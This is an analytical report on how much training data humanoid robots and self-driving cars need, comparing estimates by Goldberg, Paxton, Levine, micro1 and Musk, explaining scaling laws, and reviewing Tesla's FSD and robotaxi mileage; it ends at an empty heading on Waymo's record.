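# Training-data requirements for humanoid robots and self-driving cars: the estimates and what they rest on

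## How training data is counted for cars and robots

Developers of self-driving cars and general-purpose robots train neural networks on recordings of behaviour. A person drives a car or folds a shirt while sensors log the scene and the movements, and the network learns to produce similar movements in similar scenes. The data requirement is the number of hours of such recordings a model needs before it can drive alone, or do varied physical work in homes and factories. Published estimates for robots range from about a million hours to billions.

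The estimates vary partly because of real disagreement about how machines learn and partly because of differences in how data is counted. Companies and researchers count miles, hours, years of experience, trajectories (recordings of one attempt at a task) and tokens (the small units that make up a model's input and output). The most useful common unit is the data hour, one hour of recorded behaviour that a developer can train on. Even a count of data hours means little without knowing whether they came from a car, a robot, a wearable device or a video of a person.

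### What one training example contains

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, divides human driving into 16-second examples. The first 5 seconds provide the input: the shape of the road, the state of the traffic lights, and the position, heading, speed and size of nearby road users. The target output is how eight of those road users actually moved over the next 11 seconds. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, the model receives the current camera image, the car's speed and acceleration, and the next planned manoeuvre. It predicts 15 points along the car's path over the next 3 seconds.

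A robot example has the same structure but more numbers in the output. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of robot arms. The input in each example is three images (one from above and one from each gripper), 14 numbers for the state of the joints, and a written instruction. The output is the next 30 target positions for the joints, which cover one second of movement at 30 commands a second.

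Both kinds of model learn by imitation. The training program repeatedly compares the model's output with what the person did next and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the difference. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a report on a robot model from the electronics company Xiaomi, defines the goal as choosing the parameters θ that maximise the average of log π_θ(a | o, l). Here o is the observation, l the instruction, a the recorded sequence of actions, and π_θ(a | o, l) the probability that the model gives to that sequence. The formula does not measure whether the robot completes the task, such as folding a shirt.

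When a model trained on demonstrations acts for itself, a small error can take the car or robot off the demonstrated path, where the model has fewer examples to go on and errs more. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the classic result: if a model errs with probability ε per step in situations that the demonstrator visited, its extra error relative to the demonstrator over a task of T steps can grow as T²ε. Doubling the length of a task can then quadruple the extra error. DAgger (dataset aggregation) lets the model act, has an expert label the right action in the situations it reached, and trains the model on those labels. Under the method's assumptions, the extra error grows only in proportion to T. An hour of corrections may therefore improve a model more than an hour of flawless demonstration, though each adds one hour to a raw count of training data.

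An open-loop test compares a model's predicted actions with a recording, so the predictions don't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the model acts in a simulator or in the world, and its actions affect what it faces next. Naumann and colleagues found that open-loop error was still falling at 8,192 hours of driving data, but the distance their model covered in simulated highway driving before leaving the road stopped improving at 256 hours, at about a kilometre. Baniodeh and colleagues, with far more data and a different kind of input, found that open-loop and closed-loop results improved together. For robot arms, Allshire and colleagues found that the distance between predicted and recorded actions on held-out data tracked real success fairly well. The standard validation loss did not, and in one case it rose while the robot improved. Estimates of data needs based on open-loop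 curves therefore assume that open-loop gains carry over to closed-loop performance.

### Where robot recordings come from

Cars can collect recordings while people drive them for other reasons. For robots, someone usually has to produce the data on purpose.

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot remotely while the system logs its camera images and joint positions. The data fits the robot's own body, but every hour of recording occupies both a robot and an operator. Potter's *How to Train Your Robot* (2026) adds that operators often cannot feel what the robot touches, which makes delicate work clumsy, and that only a fraction of the recordings are useful. Wing's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics* (2026), an investor's overview, puts the cost at over $100 an hour.

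*Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to collect demonstrations without a robot. A person does the task holding a robot-like gripper with a camera on it, and researchers often call the resulting recordings UMI data. *Physical AI* reports that three people gathered 1,400 demonstrations in 30 places this way, in 12 person-hours. Because no robot arm is involved, the recordings contain no joint angles or motor behaviour, and there is no guarantee that a given robot could reach the same positions. They also contain no force measurements unless someone adds touch sensors.

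Egocentric video, filmed from a camera on a person's head or body, is cheaper still. It shows human hands with all their fingers, which *EgoLive* (2026) counts as an advantage over grippers. But according to *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), most of it contains no actions that a robot could execute. Developers have to estimate the hand movements and adapt them to a robot with different joints and sensors.

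Simulation can produce data on robot actions in almost any quantity, with exact labels, but the simulated consequences are only as accurate as the simulator's physics. Deployed robots would provide data from real work, including failures. However, a robot has to be useful before its deployment yields good data, and making it useful takes data. Deepak Pathak, chief executive of the robotics startup Skild, described this to the newsletter Understanding AI as a "chicken-and-egg problem."

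Developers combine these sources in stages. The Xiaomi model is first pretrained, a broad stage that relies mainly on handheld-gripper data, and then post-trained on high-quality robot recordings to fit it to particular machines. There is no fixed ratio for converting hours from one source into hours from another. *Physical AI* cites a study in which fewer than 1,600 simulated trajectories were as useful as 200 real ones. The study covered four tasks that the simulator reproduced closely, and *Physical AI* cautions against applying the ratio elsewhere.

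### Why the humanoid question is mostly about hands

Humanoid robots need little recorded data to learn to walk. According to Understanding AI, practically every humanoid maker teaches walking by reinforcement learning in simulation. A virtual copy of the robot tries to walk millions of times, and a program scores each attempt. The humanoid company Figure said in March 2025 that it had simulated years of experience in a few hours and that the resulting controller worked on the physical robot.

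Handling objects is harder to learn by trial and error in simulation. Random movement almost never drives in a nail, so the program rarely earns a reward to learn from. Simulators also reproduce friction and soft materials poorly. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot learned to hammer. It needed 50 hours of training with hand-made rewards for intermediate steps, but about six hours with 25 human demonstrations, which also led to better technique.

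Some researchers expect simulated data to become as useful as real recordings. A group at the Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of simulated manipulation in 94,200 varied environments, and a real robot trained on this data completed several tasks with rigid objects. The group left cloth, rope and tight insertions as open problems. If the approach extends to them, robots could need far fewer real recordings, so every estimate in real hours depends on an assumption about how much of that data simulation can replace.

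A "robot hour" is usually an hour of data from arms and grippers. In *MM-ABC*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled a training corpus from 12 datasets and 17 types of robot or device. Only one of those datasets, of some 500 hours, comes from legged humanoids. Platforms that can move around supplied 61% of the corpus, but only 26.6% of it records substantial movement of the base. The word "humanoid" is also used loosely. *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) applies it to a fleet from the Chinese company AgiBot whose machines have a mobile base and, in some cases, simple grippers. Recording data from legged machines is also slower. *RoboTacDex* (2026) cites less mature controls and the need to keep the lower body balanced, and *HumanoidUMI* (2026) cites the need for skilled operators and safety supervision.

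### Converting miles, hours, years and tokens

Each conversion depends on a number that headline figures often leave out, which for trajectories is the length of an attempt. Open X-Embodiment pools about a million trajectories. One of its organisers, quoted in IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, puts the total at about 2,000 hours, or about 7 seconds per trajectory. The two-arm recordings by Allshire and colleagues average 95 seconds.

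| Quantity | Assumption | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles, in hours | Average speed | 32,000 hours at 31 mph (Naumann and colleagues) | 80,000 hours at 12.5 mph (Baniodeh and colleagues) |
| 1 million trajectories, in hours | Length of one attempt | 2,000 hours at 7 seconds (IBM) | 26,000 hours at 95 seconds (Allshire and colleagues) |
| 1 million hours, in years | Hours in a year | 114 years, round the clock | 500 years of 2,000 working hours |
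| 1 million hours of video, in tokens | Useful tokens per frame, at 30 frames a second | 108 billion at 1 per frame | 10.8 trillion at 100 per frame |

The driving speeds probably differ because Waymo's data includes a lot of driving on dense city streets, while about 36% of NVIDIA's is on motorways.

Token counts vary the most with the method of counting. Waymo's dataset holds 447,000 hours of driving, and its model uses 2 tokens a second to describe the movement of one road user. That makes about 3 billion tokens for the Waymo car alone, or 26 billion for eight road users. The training examples are overlapping windows of driving, with a new one starting every 1.5 seconds, so the 541 million examples contain 95 billion movement tokens. Including the 673 tokens of context in each example brings the total to 459 billion, more than 140 times the smallest count, from the same hours of driving.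 The number of useful tokens in video is also uncertain. Wing observes that 30 frames of a gripper slowly approaching a cup hold much less information than 30 tokens of text. If so, each frame could hold well under one useful token.

Selection and filtering also reduce the number of hours used for training. In the corpus of Liang and colleagues, the eight sources with a stated length total more than 17,000 hours, but the whole final corpus has 5,166 hours.

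### Scaling laws and how to invert them

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's error to the amount of training data, the model's size or the computing power used to train it. Naumann and colleagues, for example, trained models on 16 hours of driving, then 32, then 64 and so on, and measured the error each time. The usual curve is a power law, L = k·D^(−a), where L is the error, D is the amount of data, k is a constant and a is the exponent that sets how fast the error falls as data increases.

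Forecasters solve the formula for the amount of data needed to reach a target error. To halve the error, the data must grow by a factor r for which r^(−a) = 1/2, so r = 2^(1/a). That means 4 times the data at a = 0.5, about 10 times at a = 0.3, and about 1,000 times at a = 0.1. The exponent matters even more for larger reductions in error. Cutting the error to a tenth takes about 2,150 times the data at a = 0.3 and 100,000 times at a = 0.2, so mismeasuring the exponent by 0.1 can change the forecast by a factor of nearly 50.

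Many fits add a floor, E, giving L = E + k·D^(−a). E is the irreducible error, which would remain even with unlimited data. If the error is now 1.0 and a = 0.3, halving it takes 10 times the data without a floor, 26 times with E = 0.2, and about 390 times with E = 0.4. If E is 0.5 or more, no amount of data is enough. Both the Waymo and the NVIDIA researchers found that adding a floor made the curve fit most of their results better.

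The source of the floor is less clear. It may be true unpredictability, since two competent drivers will not always do the same thing at a yellow light. Baniodeh and colleagues list other possible causes, including the dataset's limited size, repeated passes over it, and details of the scene that never reach the model. Their fuller formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, includes the model's size N, with A, B, α and β as fitted constants. If the model's size stays fixed, the middle term adds a constant amount to the floor, which a bigger model would reduce.

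### The target, and when data is the limit

Anyone estimating how much data is needed also has to specify what it is for. For cars, the standards body SAE International maintains a scale of driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a person supervises at all times. At Level 4, it needs no supervision within set areas and conditions, which is how driverless robotaxis operate. The car can perform the same manoeuvres at both levels, but it must fail far less often at Level 4 because nobody is supervising it.

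Robots have no agreed measure of performance, and researchers report success rates on tasks they choose themselves. One model that Allshire and colleagues trained on 7,000 hours of robot data succeeded in 73.5% of trials at throwing bottles into a bin, 23.2% at loading a dish rack and 2% at turning mugs the right way up. Whether 7,000 hours was enough depends on the task, which the term "general-purpose" leaves unspecified.

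More data may help little when something else is limiting progress. In the NVIDIA experiments, a larger network needed only about 3,000 hours of driving data to match the accuracy that a smaller one reached with 8,192. The smaller network's size was limiting its accuracy, and collecting more data was an expensive way to compensate. A robot's body can also be the limit. A hand without a sense of touch may fail at a task however many recordings its model has learned from. *Physical AI* similarly says that results in an experiment may plateau because of missing sensors, an inadequate model or an unsuitable training objective rather than a shortage of data.

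## Robot estimates based on the size of language-model datasets

Some estimates assume that a robot model needs as much training data as a language model. Language models became fluent after training on trillions of words, so robot models might handle objects just as well after training on an equal amount of recorded movement. A forecaster has to pick a language dataset and convert its words into hours of recorded movement. Depending on these choices, the estimates range from under a million hours to more than a billion.

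### Goldberg's 100,000 years

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, an editorial in *Science Robotics*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the data used to train vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text. The largest robot dataset reported by then held about one year of recordings, which many operators had produced in under a year. At that rate, Goldberg wrote, it would take 100,000 years to get a general-purpose robot trained on a ChatGPT-sized dataset. The target of 100,000 years of data is equal to about 877 million hours.

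The editorial does not show the calculation, but it refers to "commonly-accepted metrics" and cites a post on X from 12 November 2024 by Kevin Black, a researcher at the robotics startup Physical Intelligence. Goldberg gave more of the steps in interviews. In A3's *Ken Goldberg* (2025), a podcast from an automation trade association, he explained that Black's idea was to measure all the data in hours. Google and several universities had collected about 3,000 hours of robot data, and Physical Intelligence then announced 10,000. Goldberg put the data behind Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, at 1.2 billion hours of reading, or 120,000 years. That conversion assumes 10,000 hours in a year; with calendar years of 8,766 hours, the result is about 137,000 years.

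In The Investor's Podcast's *The Real Robotics Timeline w/ Ken Goldberg* (2025), Goldberg gave the reading speed as 238 words a minute. At that speed, 877 million hours is 12.5 trillion words, or about 16 trillion tokens at a typical 1.3 tokens per word. The conversion therefore equates one second of robot data with about five tokens of text. That rate is based on how fast people read, and nobody has shown that it is related to how much a model learns from a second of towel-folding data.

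Goldberg has also described the language data in different ways. The editorial counts text and images, but in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he spoke only of text, and treated the text on the internet and the text used to train language models as the same amount. The estimated reading time depends heavily on the amount of text chosen. Li, in a blog post on robot data, puts the text for language-model pretraining at 300 trillion tokens, which would take 1.8 million years to read at Goldberg's speed. The 2 trillion tokens used to train Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, would take about 12,000 years. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumed "trillions" of tokens and a speed of 300 words a minute, and calculated a reading time of 100 million hours. He equated this with 20,000 years, which requires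 reading for nearly 14 hours a day.

Robot datasets have grown since 2024. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, leading developers now report 10,000 to 20,000 hours of robot data, and one reports "tens of thousands". The pretraining set for *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* contains over 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years, of handheld-gripper data. If gripper recordings count, the ratio of language-model data to robot data has fallen from about 100,000 to about 9,000 in under two years. Goldberg's waiting time also assumes a constant rate of collection. If the total amount of robot data doubled every year, it would grow 100,000-fold in about 17 years.

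Goldberg called the comparison "somewhat naive" in the A3 interview and told The Investor's Podcast that he was "sort of exaggerating to make a point". He does not defend the number as a forecast, but he does predict in The Robot Report that humanoids won't work as surgeons or butlers within ten years.

Two other papers give similar ratios. *Real2Render2Real* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which Goldberg co-wrote, puts the largest teleoperation datasets at less than 1/100,000 the size of the data used to train leading language and vision-language models. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) gives a ratio of 1/200,000 for Open X-Embodiment, the pooled academic dataset. Both ratios describe how much data existed, not how much a robot needs.

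### Paxton's calculation

The roboticist Chris Paxton started from the same gap in *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* and concluded that a well-funded company could close it within a few years. His essay gives every step, so readers can substitute their own assumptions.

Paxton's target is 2 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 2's training set. He assumes that a robot records 10 frames a second and that each frame provides one useful token. A year has 31,557,600 seconds, so one robot would need about 6,340 years to reach the target. (The essay gives 6,377, a small error that doesn't affect the rounded estimate.) No robot runs all the time or learns something every second, so Paxton multiplies by ten and rounds up to 70,000 robot-years.

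Paxton then reduces the estimate to 70 years by assuming a fleet of 1,000 robots. Adding ten years of simulated data for every year of robot data cuts it to 7 years, and adding human video in the same ratio cuts it to 0.7. He expects such a project to cost about a billion dollars and names Figure and Tesla as two companies that could perhaps afford it.

Running 1,000 robots for 0.7 years gives about 6 million hours of operation. Paxton assumes that only a tenth of that is useful, which leaves roughly 600,000 hours of robot data. Goldberg's figure is more than 1,000 times larger, although both estimates are based on the amount of data used to train a language model.

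The least certain input is the number of useful tokens per second. *Being-H0.5* (2026), a report on a robot model, describes a robot corpus of 14,000 hours with 45.7 billion visual tokens and 30 million text tokens. If those counts cover the whole corpus, each second holds about 900 visual tokens and 0.6 text tokens. Paxton's figure of 10 useful tokens per second is between the two. He notes that a real image takes at least hundreds of tokens and that he is simply assuming most of them are useless.

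This table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest as Paxton set them.

| Assumption | Paxton's value | Alternative | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 2 trillion tokens | 16 trillion, as in Goldberg's conversion | 5.6 years |
| Useful tokens per second | 10 | 900, counting every visual token | 3 days |
| Useful tokens per second | 10 | 0.6, counting only text | 12 years |
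| Share of time that yields useful data | 1/10 | 1/3 | 0.2 years |
| Robots | 1,000 | 100 | 7 years |
| Simulated years per robot year | 10 | 100 | 0.07 years |
| Simulated years per robot year | 10 | None | 7 years |
| Human-video years per robot year | 10 | None | 7 years |
| How simulation and video combine | Multiplied | Added | 3.3 years |

Changing several assumptions at once affects the estimate much more. With text tokens only, 100 robots, no simulation and no human video, the fleet would need about 12,000 years to collect the data.

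The last row of the table concerns how Paxton combines the data sources. If each robot year comes with ten simulated years and ten years of video, the total is 21 years of data. But Paxton divides by 100, which treats each source as multiplying the value of the other. He acknowledges that he assumes the sources "stack", and that this assumption fails if the hard part of robotics is the physical contact between a gripper and an object.

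The ratios are also less well supported than they look. Paxton first considered a ratio of 100 to 1 for simulation, based on a study that used 1,000 simulated demonstrations and 10 real ones, then chose 10 to 1 to be cautious. But the study's ratio only describes the mix of data the researchers used, and doesn't show that the simulated demonstrations replaced 990 real ones.

Yu and colleagues measured roughly how many synthetic demonstrations can replace one real one. From a phone scan of the objects and one video of a person doing the task, their software rendered 1,000 robot demonstrations. Over five tasks, with 15 trials for each result, models trained on these performed about as well as models trained on 150 teleoperated demonstrations, a ratio of about seven to one. At that ratio, ten simulated years would replace about a year and a half of robot data. With equal numbers, real demonstrations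 usually gave better results. On one task, placing a mug on a coffee maker, one model succeeded 73% of the time when trained on 150 real demonstrations and 33% when trained on 150 synthetic ones. The method handles only rigid or jointed objects, so the ratio could be worse for cloth. But one graphics processor produced demonstrations 27 times as fast as a human operator, so synthetic data may be worth using even at a poor ratio.

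### Levine's comparison and the million-hour figure

In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, how the company's data compared with the internet-scale data used for pretraining. Levine said this was hard to answer because successive moments of robot experience are so similar. He suggested the much smaller datasets used for multimodal training (on text and images together) as a better comparison, and recalled that the difference was "between one and two orders of magnitude", or 10 to 100 times.

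Goldberg's ratio for a dataset from the same company is about 100,000. Levine's is at least 1,000 times smaller, mostly because they compared the robot data with different things. Levine did not name the multimodal datasets in his comparison or say whether he counted tokens, images or bytes.

The investor Wing used Levine's remark to estimate how much data robots need. Physical Intelligence's first model, π0, had about 10,000 hours of robot data, so Wing concluded that closing the gap "means something like 1 million hours". That is 100 times as much, the upper end of Levine's range. The lower end, 10 times as much, gives 100,000 hours, which Xiaomi has already passed with gripper data. The starting figure is also doubtful, because it dates from 2024 and Levine was speaking in 2025, when the company may have had more data. If it had 30,000 hours, the same reasoning gives 300,000 to 3 million.

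When Patel asked whether robots would need 100 or 1,000 times more data, Levine declined to name a figure. He said it was reasonable to infer that robots needed as much experience as language models, but that "we don't know that". He preferred to ask how much data a robot needs before it can do useful work and collect more data while working. That amount could be far smaller than full generality requires, and it depends on how narrow the first job is.

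### The billion-hour claims

People in the industry cite a billion hours of training data as the requirement for a human-level robot "brain", without giving a calculation. The number is close to the 1.2 billion hours of reading that Goldberg cited for Qwen. It also matches Li's figure for all the video on the internet, which Li gives as a measure of supply. People repeating either figure could easily start to treat it as a requirement, though there is no evidence that this happened.

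Even the amount of video on YouTube is uncertain. Goldberg puts the total at 35,000 years, or about 307 million hours, while Wing estimates that YouTube adds about that much every year.

The data company micro1 gives a higher estimate. Its executives say robots may ultimately need "billions of hours" to work reliably in diverse environments, according to Humanoid.guide's *Human video data emerges as key to training humanoid robots*, a summary of a CNN report. The article cites variation in household layouts, objects and behaviour, which is a sensible reason to expect a large number. But deriving a specific number would require at least the number of different situations a robot must learn from and the hours needed for each, and the article gives neither. The estimate is also for egocentric video of people, so it is not directly comparable with one for teleoperated robot data.

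micro1 sells this kind of video. It has about 4,000 contributors and produces more than 160,000 hours a month, a rate at which a billion hours would take about 520 years. A larger requirement means a larger market for its product.

Other forecasters have financial interests too. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose package-sorting machines follow the strategy his editorial recommends, and the editorial discloses this. Levine's company benefits if investors believe the goal is near. These interests don't make the estimates wrong, but they matter most for micro1's figure, because it comes with no reasoning an outsider could check.

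### Whether robots need as much data as language models

Goldberg, Paxton and Wing all compare robot data with the amount of data used to train language or multimodal models. The best argument for this comparison is that robot models often use the same kind of network as language models and also learn by imitating recorded examples, so they may use data about as inefficiently. People learn from far less. A twenty-year-old has been awake for about 117,000 hours, and 877 million hours is about 7,500 times that. Language models use so much text because of how they learn, so a robot model that learned differently might need much less data.

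The comparison also leaves out what robot models gain from earlier training on other data. Physical Intelligence built π0 on a vision-language model that had already trained on internet-scale data, so the model had learned from some of the text and images behind Goldberg's 100,000-year figure before it trained on any robot data. Levine told Patel that this ability to use prior knowledge was the main benefit that recent AI had brought to robotics. Developers also continue to use vision-language data in later training. It makes up one in ten examples in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* pretraining, to preserve what the model already knows.

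Pretraining on vision-language data may greatly reduce the data a robot needs for recognition and planning, but leave the amount it needs for physical contact almost unchanged. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey, credits vision-language data with teaching models about objects, their functions and likely outcomes, but even first-person video with captions does not directly supervise a robot's actions. Goldberg made a similar distinction on The Investor's Podcast, saying that a robot can now find an orange jumper on request, and that the hard part is putting it on someone and buttoning it. The robot must learn the forces and small deformations involved in buttoning from a source other than vision-language data.

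Redundant frames also complicate the comparison. The less new information an hour of robot data contains, the more hours it takes to match a language dataset, though a developer who could pick out the informative moments would need fewer. Levine pointed out to Patel that text already leaves out most of what people don't care about, while a model predicting video of a street could use its capacity to predict the clouds. He expects a robot's task to focus it on what matters. That would raise the number of useful tokens per second, the input that most affects Paxton's result, but nobody has measured by how much.

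The requirement could also be larger. Goldberg told A3 that a sentence is a one-dimensional sequence of discrete words, whereas a robot has to turn a stream of images into coordinated movements of many joints. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* suggests that robot models may need far more data than purly digital systems. A reader commented on Paxton's essay that two robots may have to pick up the same cup differently, whereas a word is the same for every language model. In the worst case, each type of robot would need its own 2 trillion tokens.

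A more basic problem is that none of these estimates specifies what the robot should be able to do. Goldberg's conversion uses 16 trillion tokens, eight times Llama 2's 2 trillion, yet either amount can produce a model that holds a conversation. Developers chose the size of those datasets based on the text and computing power they had, so the datasets show how much data was enough for models of a certain quality, not the minimum that would have worked.

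Robot models already show some unplanned abilities with much smaller datasets than language models used. Levine described a laundry-folding robot that picked up two shirts by accident, began folding one, and threw the other back in the bin when it got in the way. Nobody had set out to collect data for that. Live in the Future, a commentary site, observes that a later Physical Intelligence model, π0.7, shows early signs of combining skills in new ways with about a millionth of the data that language models used. It suggests that models may learn more from each example of a physical task than from each example of text, or that π0.7 may only be filling in between similar tasks. These explanations differ mainly on unfamiliar tasks, so success at folding laundry doesn't settle which is right.

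Another of Levine's answers suggests that a single total for the data robots need may be the wrong thing to estimate. When Patel asked why the company didn't hire 100 times as many operators, Levine said that this would teach robots more tasks of the kind they could already do. Making robots faster, more reliable and better with unusual cases also takes scale, but researchers still have to work out which data, settings and methods bring those improvements.

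### Goldberg's case for conventional engineering

Goldberg uses the data gap to argue for how robots should be built. He expects learned models to win eventually, but considers teleoperation too slow, and simulation and internet video too inaccurate for handling objects. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. The remaining source of data is robots doing paid work, but customers won't pay for unreliable robots.

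Goldberg proposes reaching that reliability with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering". Engineers divide the job into modules, such as estimating where an object is, planning a path for the arm and correcting its motion. They base many of these on geometry and physics, and can test or replace each one separately. They use learned models for the parts where those work best. The robot then pays for itself at a narrow job while recording data, which its makers use to improve it and move on to related jobs. Goldberg expects robots to progress from warehouses to factories, then hospitals, then homes.

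Goldberg cites Waymo and his own Ambi Robotics as examples. Ambi's machines have sorted over 100 million packages and in four years recorded 22 years of data, about 193,000 hours. He told A3 that a model trained on 1% of that data picked up packages more accurately than the company's earlier system. He told The Investor's Podcast that the work also exposed a gap in the laboratory tests, where researchers had tried car keys, toys and oddly shaped printed objects but hardly any of the bags that are common in shipping. A suction cup that lands on a fold in a bag loses its grip when the fold opens.

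The plan's weakness is that data from one narrow job may not help with others. Ambi has about 19 times as many hours of data as π0 had, but they come from handling packages. Wing warns that such data may not generalise even to similar tasks, and Paxton doubts that industrial settings offer enough variety. Goldberg replies that skills can spread step by step, and Ambi has used its sorting data to help build a machine that stacks boxes, though stacking is still very different from housework.

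How much this strategy matters depends on which estimate is closer to the truth. Wing says teleoperation costs at least $100 an hour. At that rate, a million hours would cost $100 million, which a well-funded startup could pay before selling any robots. Goldberg's 877 million hours would cost about $88 billion, so robots would almost certainly have to earn money while they collect the data.

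## Announced mileage targets and the record of self-driving fleets

Nobody can check whether robots need a billion hours of data, because nobody has collected that much, but estimates for self-driving cars are easier to test. In January 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said how many miles of data safe unsupervised driving would require. Four months later Tesla's customers had driven that many miles and still had to supervise their cars. Waymo had started running driverless cars years earlier with a tiny fraction of that mileage.

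### From 6 billion miles to 10 billion

Musk gave his first figure in 2016, in Tesla's strategy statement *Master Plan, Part Deux*, where he expected worldwide regulatory approval to take about 6 billion miles. He expected this delay even once the software was far better than an average driver, so the miles were more evidence for regulators than material for training. Tesla's cars were then covering just over 3 million miles a day, and at that rate 6 billion would have taken about five and a half years. Musk was still giving the same estimate when Tesla was testing its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) with customers, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk still estimates 6 billion Tesla FSD miles*.

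Musk's second figure was for training. He wrote on X that safe unsupervised driving needs "roughly 10 billion miles of training data" because "reality has a super long tail of complexity". The long tail is the many situations that are each rare but that a driver will meet sooner or later. According to Teslarati's *Tesla's Elon Musk*, he was replying to Paul Beisel, formerly of Apple and Rivian, who had argued that rivals could not catch up with Tesla through simulation and limited driving on real roads. The 10-billion-mile requirement suited that argument because Tesla's customers had driven about 7 billion miles with FSD engaged, which put Tesla most of the way there and its competitors far behind.

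Electrek's *Elon Musk moves goalpost again* (2026) treated the new figure as a replacement for the old one, which is a little unfair because one was about persuading regulators and the other about training a model. But neither came with a calculation, and both are suspiciously round. Tesla's plan, for example, also gave the 6 billion miles as 10 billion kilometres.

The target was vague in other ways too. CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* asked whether the target included miles driven on older versions of FSD, which made constant mistakes. Musk's post also left open whether the finished system should handle snow and low sun, what sensors it would have, and whether Tesla or the owner would be liable for a crash.

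At an assumed average of 30 mph, 10 billion miles is about 330 million hours of driving. Of Tesla's first 10 billion FSD miles, customers drove over 3.7 billion in cities, according to Carscoops' *Musk Said 10 Billion Miles Would Crack ‘Safe Unsupervised’ FSD*. Assuming 20 mph in cities and 55 mph elsewhere gives a similar total, about 300 million hours. Goldberg's target for robots, 877 million hours, is less than three times as large. However, Tesla trains on only some of the hours its cars drive.

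### Passing the target

Tesla's fleet passed 10 billion FSD miles in May 2026. Electrek had projected July, and CleanTechnica's estimate pointed to about September. Both projections were too late because daily FSD mileage doubled, from 14 million at the start of the year to about 29 million by late April, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026). If that rate has held, the total is now about 16 billion.

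Nothing changed for customers when FSD reached 10 billion miles. It remained a Level 2 system, with the driver responsible for the driving. Tesla's safety page reported one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD engaged, against one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. Carscoops pointed out that most FSD miles are on highways, where crashes are less common. Tesla considers its own manually driven cars the best comparison, and FSD does better than those too. Both comparisons measure the software with a human supervising, so neither shows how the software would do alone.

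Tesla missed its promise of unsupervised FSD by the end of 2025. By May 2026, Musk was giving the last quarter of that year as the earliest date for customers' cars. In October, Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, moved it to the second quarter of 2027. Even then, according to Lambert's *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (2026), owners would be adding their cars to the fleet Tesla manages, and the cars would drive unsupervised only where Tesla's robotaxis already operate.

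The first US customers received FSD 15, Tesla's newest software, in late November. Musk says the same version runs in Tesla's robotaxis, but customers' cars still need a driver, according to Schock (2026) in *FSD 15 ist da*. The Cybercab may soon be a partial exception. Tesla has put it on sale to the public and plans to start deliveries in December, according to Klender (2026) in *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*. It has no steering wheel or pedals, so an owner can't take over the controls.

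### What Tesla runs without supervision

Unsupervised driving in Tesla's robotaxi service has grown quickly from almost nothing. The service started in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars, each with a human monitor. Musk announced the first rides without a monitor in January 2026, when the FSD total was about 7 billion miles. In March, Electrek (2026) reported that only one such car was running at a time, in a small part of Austin. By July Tesla had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles across six cities in Texas and Florida, and by October nearly 2 million.

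Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that the fleet drove 558,000 miles with no monitor on board in its best week up to mid-October. In the week ending 18 October, 438,000 of the miles were in Austin.

On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not specify whether this included supervised driving. Unsupervised miles alone could have reached 10 million by then only if the weekly total grew by roughly 20 to 25% every week after mid-October. That is possible, since the Austin total grew by 30% in the week to 18 October. The whole fleet has more than 1,300 vehicles, according to the crowd-sourced site Robotaxi Tracker.

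The service areas were still small in October. Lambert describes most of them as small parts of their cities, where the cars keep to low-speed routes and largely stay off highways. *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla had 34 cars in Houston when it enlarged its zone there that month. In the San Francisco Bay Area, every car still had a safety driver. Tesla has since extended the Austin zone into the northern suburbs, and it plans to start Cybercab service in Miami on 10 December.

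Tesla reported "zero notable incidents" over its robotaxis' first 380,000 unsupervised miles, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. This is weak evidence of safety, because human drivers would average only about 1.2 injury crashes and less than 0.1 serious-injury crashes over that distance, at the crash rates Waymo uses for Austin.

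An earlier record, from the Austin fleet, looks worse. The fleet then ran almost entirely with monitors and reported 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles through February 2026, about four times the human rate by Electrek's estimate. The comparison is rough because robotaxi operators report minor contact that human drivers often don't. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) allowed for unreported minor crashes and still estimated about 3.5 times the human rate.

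### Waymo's record

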